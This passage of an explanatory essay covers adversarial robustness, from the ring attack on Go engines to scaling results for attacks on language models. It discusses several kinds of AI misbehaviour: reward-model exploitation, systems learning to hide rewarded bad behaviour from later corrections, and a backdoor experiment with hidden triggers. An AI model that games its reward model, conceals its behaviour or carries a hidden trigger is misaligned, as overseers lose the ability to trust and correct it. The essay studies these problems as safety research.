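Gwern also suggested that Go networks might be about a thousand times too small to be robust. The idea comes from mathematical work on networks that fit noisy data. To fit $n$ training examples at all, a network needs roughly $n$ parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. To fit them smoothly, so that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output, it needs roughly

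$$p \approx n \times d$$

parameters, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the examples vary. One speculative estimate for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is about 100 billion. Go networks have around 0.1 billion, and Gwern assumed that Go is about as hard as ImageNet.

This figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. KataGo's 2022 network had trained on 2.9 billion positions, while the usual ImageNet training set has little more than a million pictures, so the formula taken literally would require far more than 100 billion parameters. But Go positions are much more alike than photographs are. A Go engine also needs more than smoothness. A single stone can decide whether a huge group lives, and the network's estimate should then change completely. With rings, though, the estimate changed completely when an edit made no real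 difference.

Nobody has tested the idea on Go. In mid-2026, KataGo's largest networks were still under a gigabyte, or at most about half a billion parameters at two bytes each.

Image classifiers seem to get more robust as they grow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the average success rate of attacks, in percent, to the formula $141.18 - 13.39\log_{10}x$, where $x$ is the number of parameters. Every tenfold increase in size therefore lowers the rate by about 13 percentage points. But the average covers attacks such as random noise, shapes laid over the picture and unusual renderings of objects, which don't adapt to the network under test. KataGo's repaired networks also did well against attacks that didn't adapt.

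### Does robustness cost playing strength?

Even a large network has to divide its capacity among everything it learns, so repairing one weakness could make the engine weaker elsewhere. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it has no fundamental conflict between playing well on average and playing well under attack.

Image classification can have such a conflict. Suppose one feature of a picture identifies the object 95% of the time, and an attacker can't alter it. Many fainter features together identify the object 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all with changes too small to see. The most accurate classifier relies on the faint features and fails under attack. A robust classifier has to ignore them, which makes it four percentage points less accurate.

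A perfect Go player never faces this choice, because perfect play wins from every winning position, whoever the opponent is. The player might choose a move to suit the opponent only in a lost position, for example to set a trap that the opponent is likely to fall into.

Real networks have limited size and training time, and have to choose what to learn. Suppose a network's error on each kind of position is inversely proportional to the capacity it uses for that kind. If rings make up a share $w$ of the training and get a share $c$ of the capacity, the total error is proportional to

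$$\frac{1-w}{1-c} + \frac{w}{c}$$

which is smallest when

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \sqrt{\frac{w}{1-w}}$$

Increasing the share of rings in training from 0.1% to 0.3% then lowers the error on rings by 41% and raises the error on ordinary positions by only 2%. Increasing it to 18%, the share of games that Tseng and colleagues gave to the adversary, lowers the error on rings by 90% but raises the ordinary error by 42%. A network with 1.42 times the capacity would offset that increase. Real networks won't follow this formula exactly, but it shows how the harm to ordinary play can grow from slight to large as the share of rings rises, even though nothing in Go prevents a network from playing both kinds of position well.

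The results roughly match this expectation. KataGo's main run, with its small share of ring training, kept getting stronger but stayed vulnerable to ring attacks. The ninth victim trained far more against rings and became weaker at ordinary Go, though perhaps partly for other reasons. *Adversarial policies in Go* calls it an open problem to make an engine immune to the ring attack while keeping it strong.

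The usual measure of strength is also biased against repairs. Engines are rated on games against other engines, which hardly ever attack a ring, so learning to defend rings barely raises a network's rating. A developer who picks networks by rating will tend to pick those that used their capacity for something else.

### Is repeated correction only a cost in data?

Repeated correction also matters for language models. Developers often train them using a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to predict how people would rate an answer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR AI's research agenda, warns that many plans for controlling AI depend on helper networks like this and will fail if the main system can exploit them.

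The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed, in a discussion with Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the ring attack. He argued that if the main system finds a bad answer that the reward model scores highly, it will give more answers of that kind. People will then rate those answers badly, and the reward model will learn from the ratings to score them lower. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate about the answers that the main system is giving at the time. If it isn't robust, people have to supply ratings more often, but Greenblatt thought that this extra work should shrink with larger models because they learn from fewer examples.

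Gleave mostly agreed about this simple arrangement. At worst, the main system would go from one trick to the next and never become useful, which probably isn't dangerous. But Gleave thought correcting it might take an enormous amount of data. If the tricks differ in 20 yes-or-no features, a learner that needs one correction per feature needs 20, while a learner that needs one for every combination needs $2^{20}$, more than a million. In the second case, Gleave argued, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people rate the main system's answers directly.

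Gleave had other worries that more data wouldn't remove. People can't correct an answer that is too complex for them to judge. And if training rewards bad behaviour for a while, later corrections might teach the system to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Greenblatt expected an exploited reward model to make a system less useful, not dangerous. The problem would also show up early, because even a simple system can exploit a bad reward model, and companies would want to fix it.

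Gleave proposed a way to avoid rewarding the bad behaviour at all. After people had corrected the reward model, the developers would restore the main system to its state before it learned that behaviour and retrain it. This would be slower, and the extra time would show how serious a problem the lack of robustness is.

The nine rounds of adversarial training in Go are a similar loop, with game results in place of human ratings. They support Gleave's point that a learner may need a great many corrections, since the victims learned from each attack but still lost to a simple ring after nine rounds. They don't refute Greenblatt, because the test was much harder than the one a reward model faces. Each adversary could practise for a long time against a fixed victim, while Greenblatt's reward model keeps changing as people correct it. But Go also made the loop easier in one respect, because the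 rules always settle who won, while human raters can be wrong.

Later work on reward models doesn't settle the matter. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from the same family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better the larger the model was. So making a reward model larger doesn't reliably make it more robust. But as far as the researchers know, none of the three had been trained against attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly a larger model would learn from corrections, which Greenblatt's argument depended on.

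### Other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues think robustness will be harder to achieve elsewhere than in Go. A Go engine plays far better than any human, its opponent can only make legal moves, and everyone agrees on what counts as losing. If straightforward defences can't make an engine with these advantages robust, they argue, they probably can't do so for systems that deal with the open-ended real world either. Gleave said the Go results made him expect scale to improve robustness less than he had previously thought.

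Studies of language models give a mixed picture. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyses data on text classifiers of different sizes that trained against attacks. The compute needed to bring the attacks' success rate below 10% grew as

$$B(N) \propto N^{0.60}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model. A model ten times as large needed only about four times as much defensive training, so defence became cheaper relative to size. But Canale also notes a finding from the study that produced the data: attackers gain more from extra compute than defenders do from adversarial training.

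*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) likewise finds that larger models gain more from adversarial training, although the training lowers their accuracy on ordinary text. It tests small, old models such as GPT-2-large. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tests three chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models took more compute to attack, but their robustness didn't necessarily increase to match, and the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. This is a little like KataGo, where some defences made attacks harder but didn't prevent them.

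In another experiment, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor. General safety training that didn't use the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. In Go, too, defending against an attack was easy only when the attack was known. But a planted backdoor is artificial and may be harder to remove than a mistake a model learned on its own.

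The comparison between Go engines and language models is weak in several ways. KataGo learns almost entirely from games and can't use verbal advice. A person can tell a beginner to capture the stones inside the ring, and can instruct a language model just as easily, though the model may not follow the instruction reliably. A language model can also work through a problem in writing before it answers, while KataGo's network evaluates each position in a single pass and stores no reasoning between moves. Language models also learn from a huge range of human writing, which may include plenty about situations that would be rare in self-play.

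A company that keeps its language model on its own computers can also watch for attacks and respond to them, which KataGo's developers can't do. It loses that protection if it releases the model's weights. Even without the weights, an attacker may be able to practise on a similar public model, much as the adversary trained to beat KataGo also won a few games against Leela Zero.
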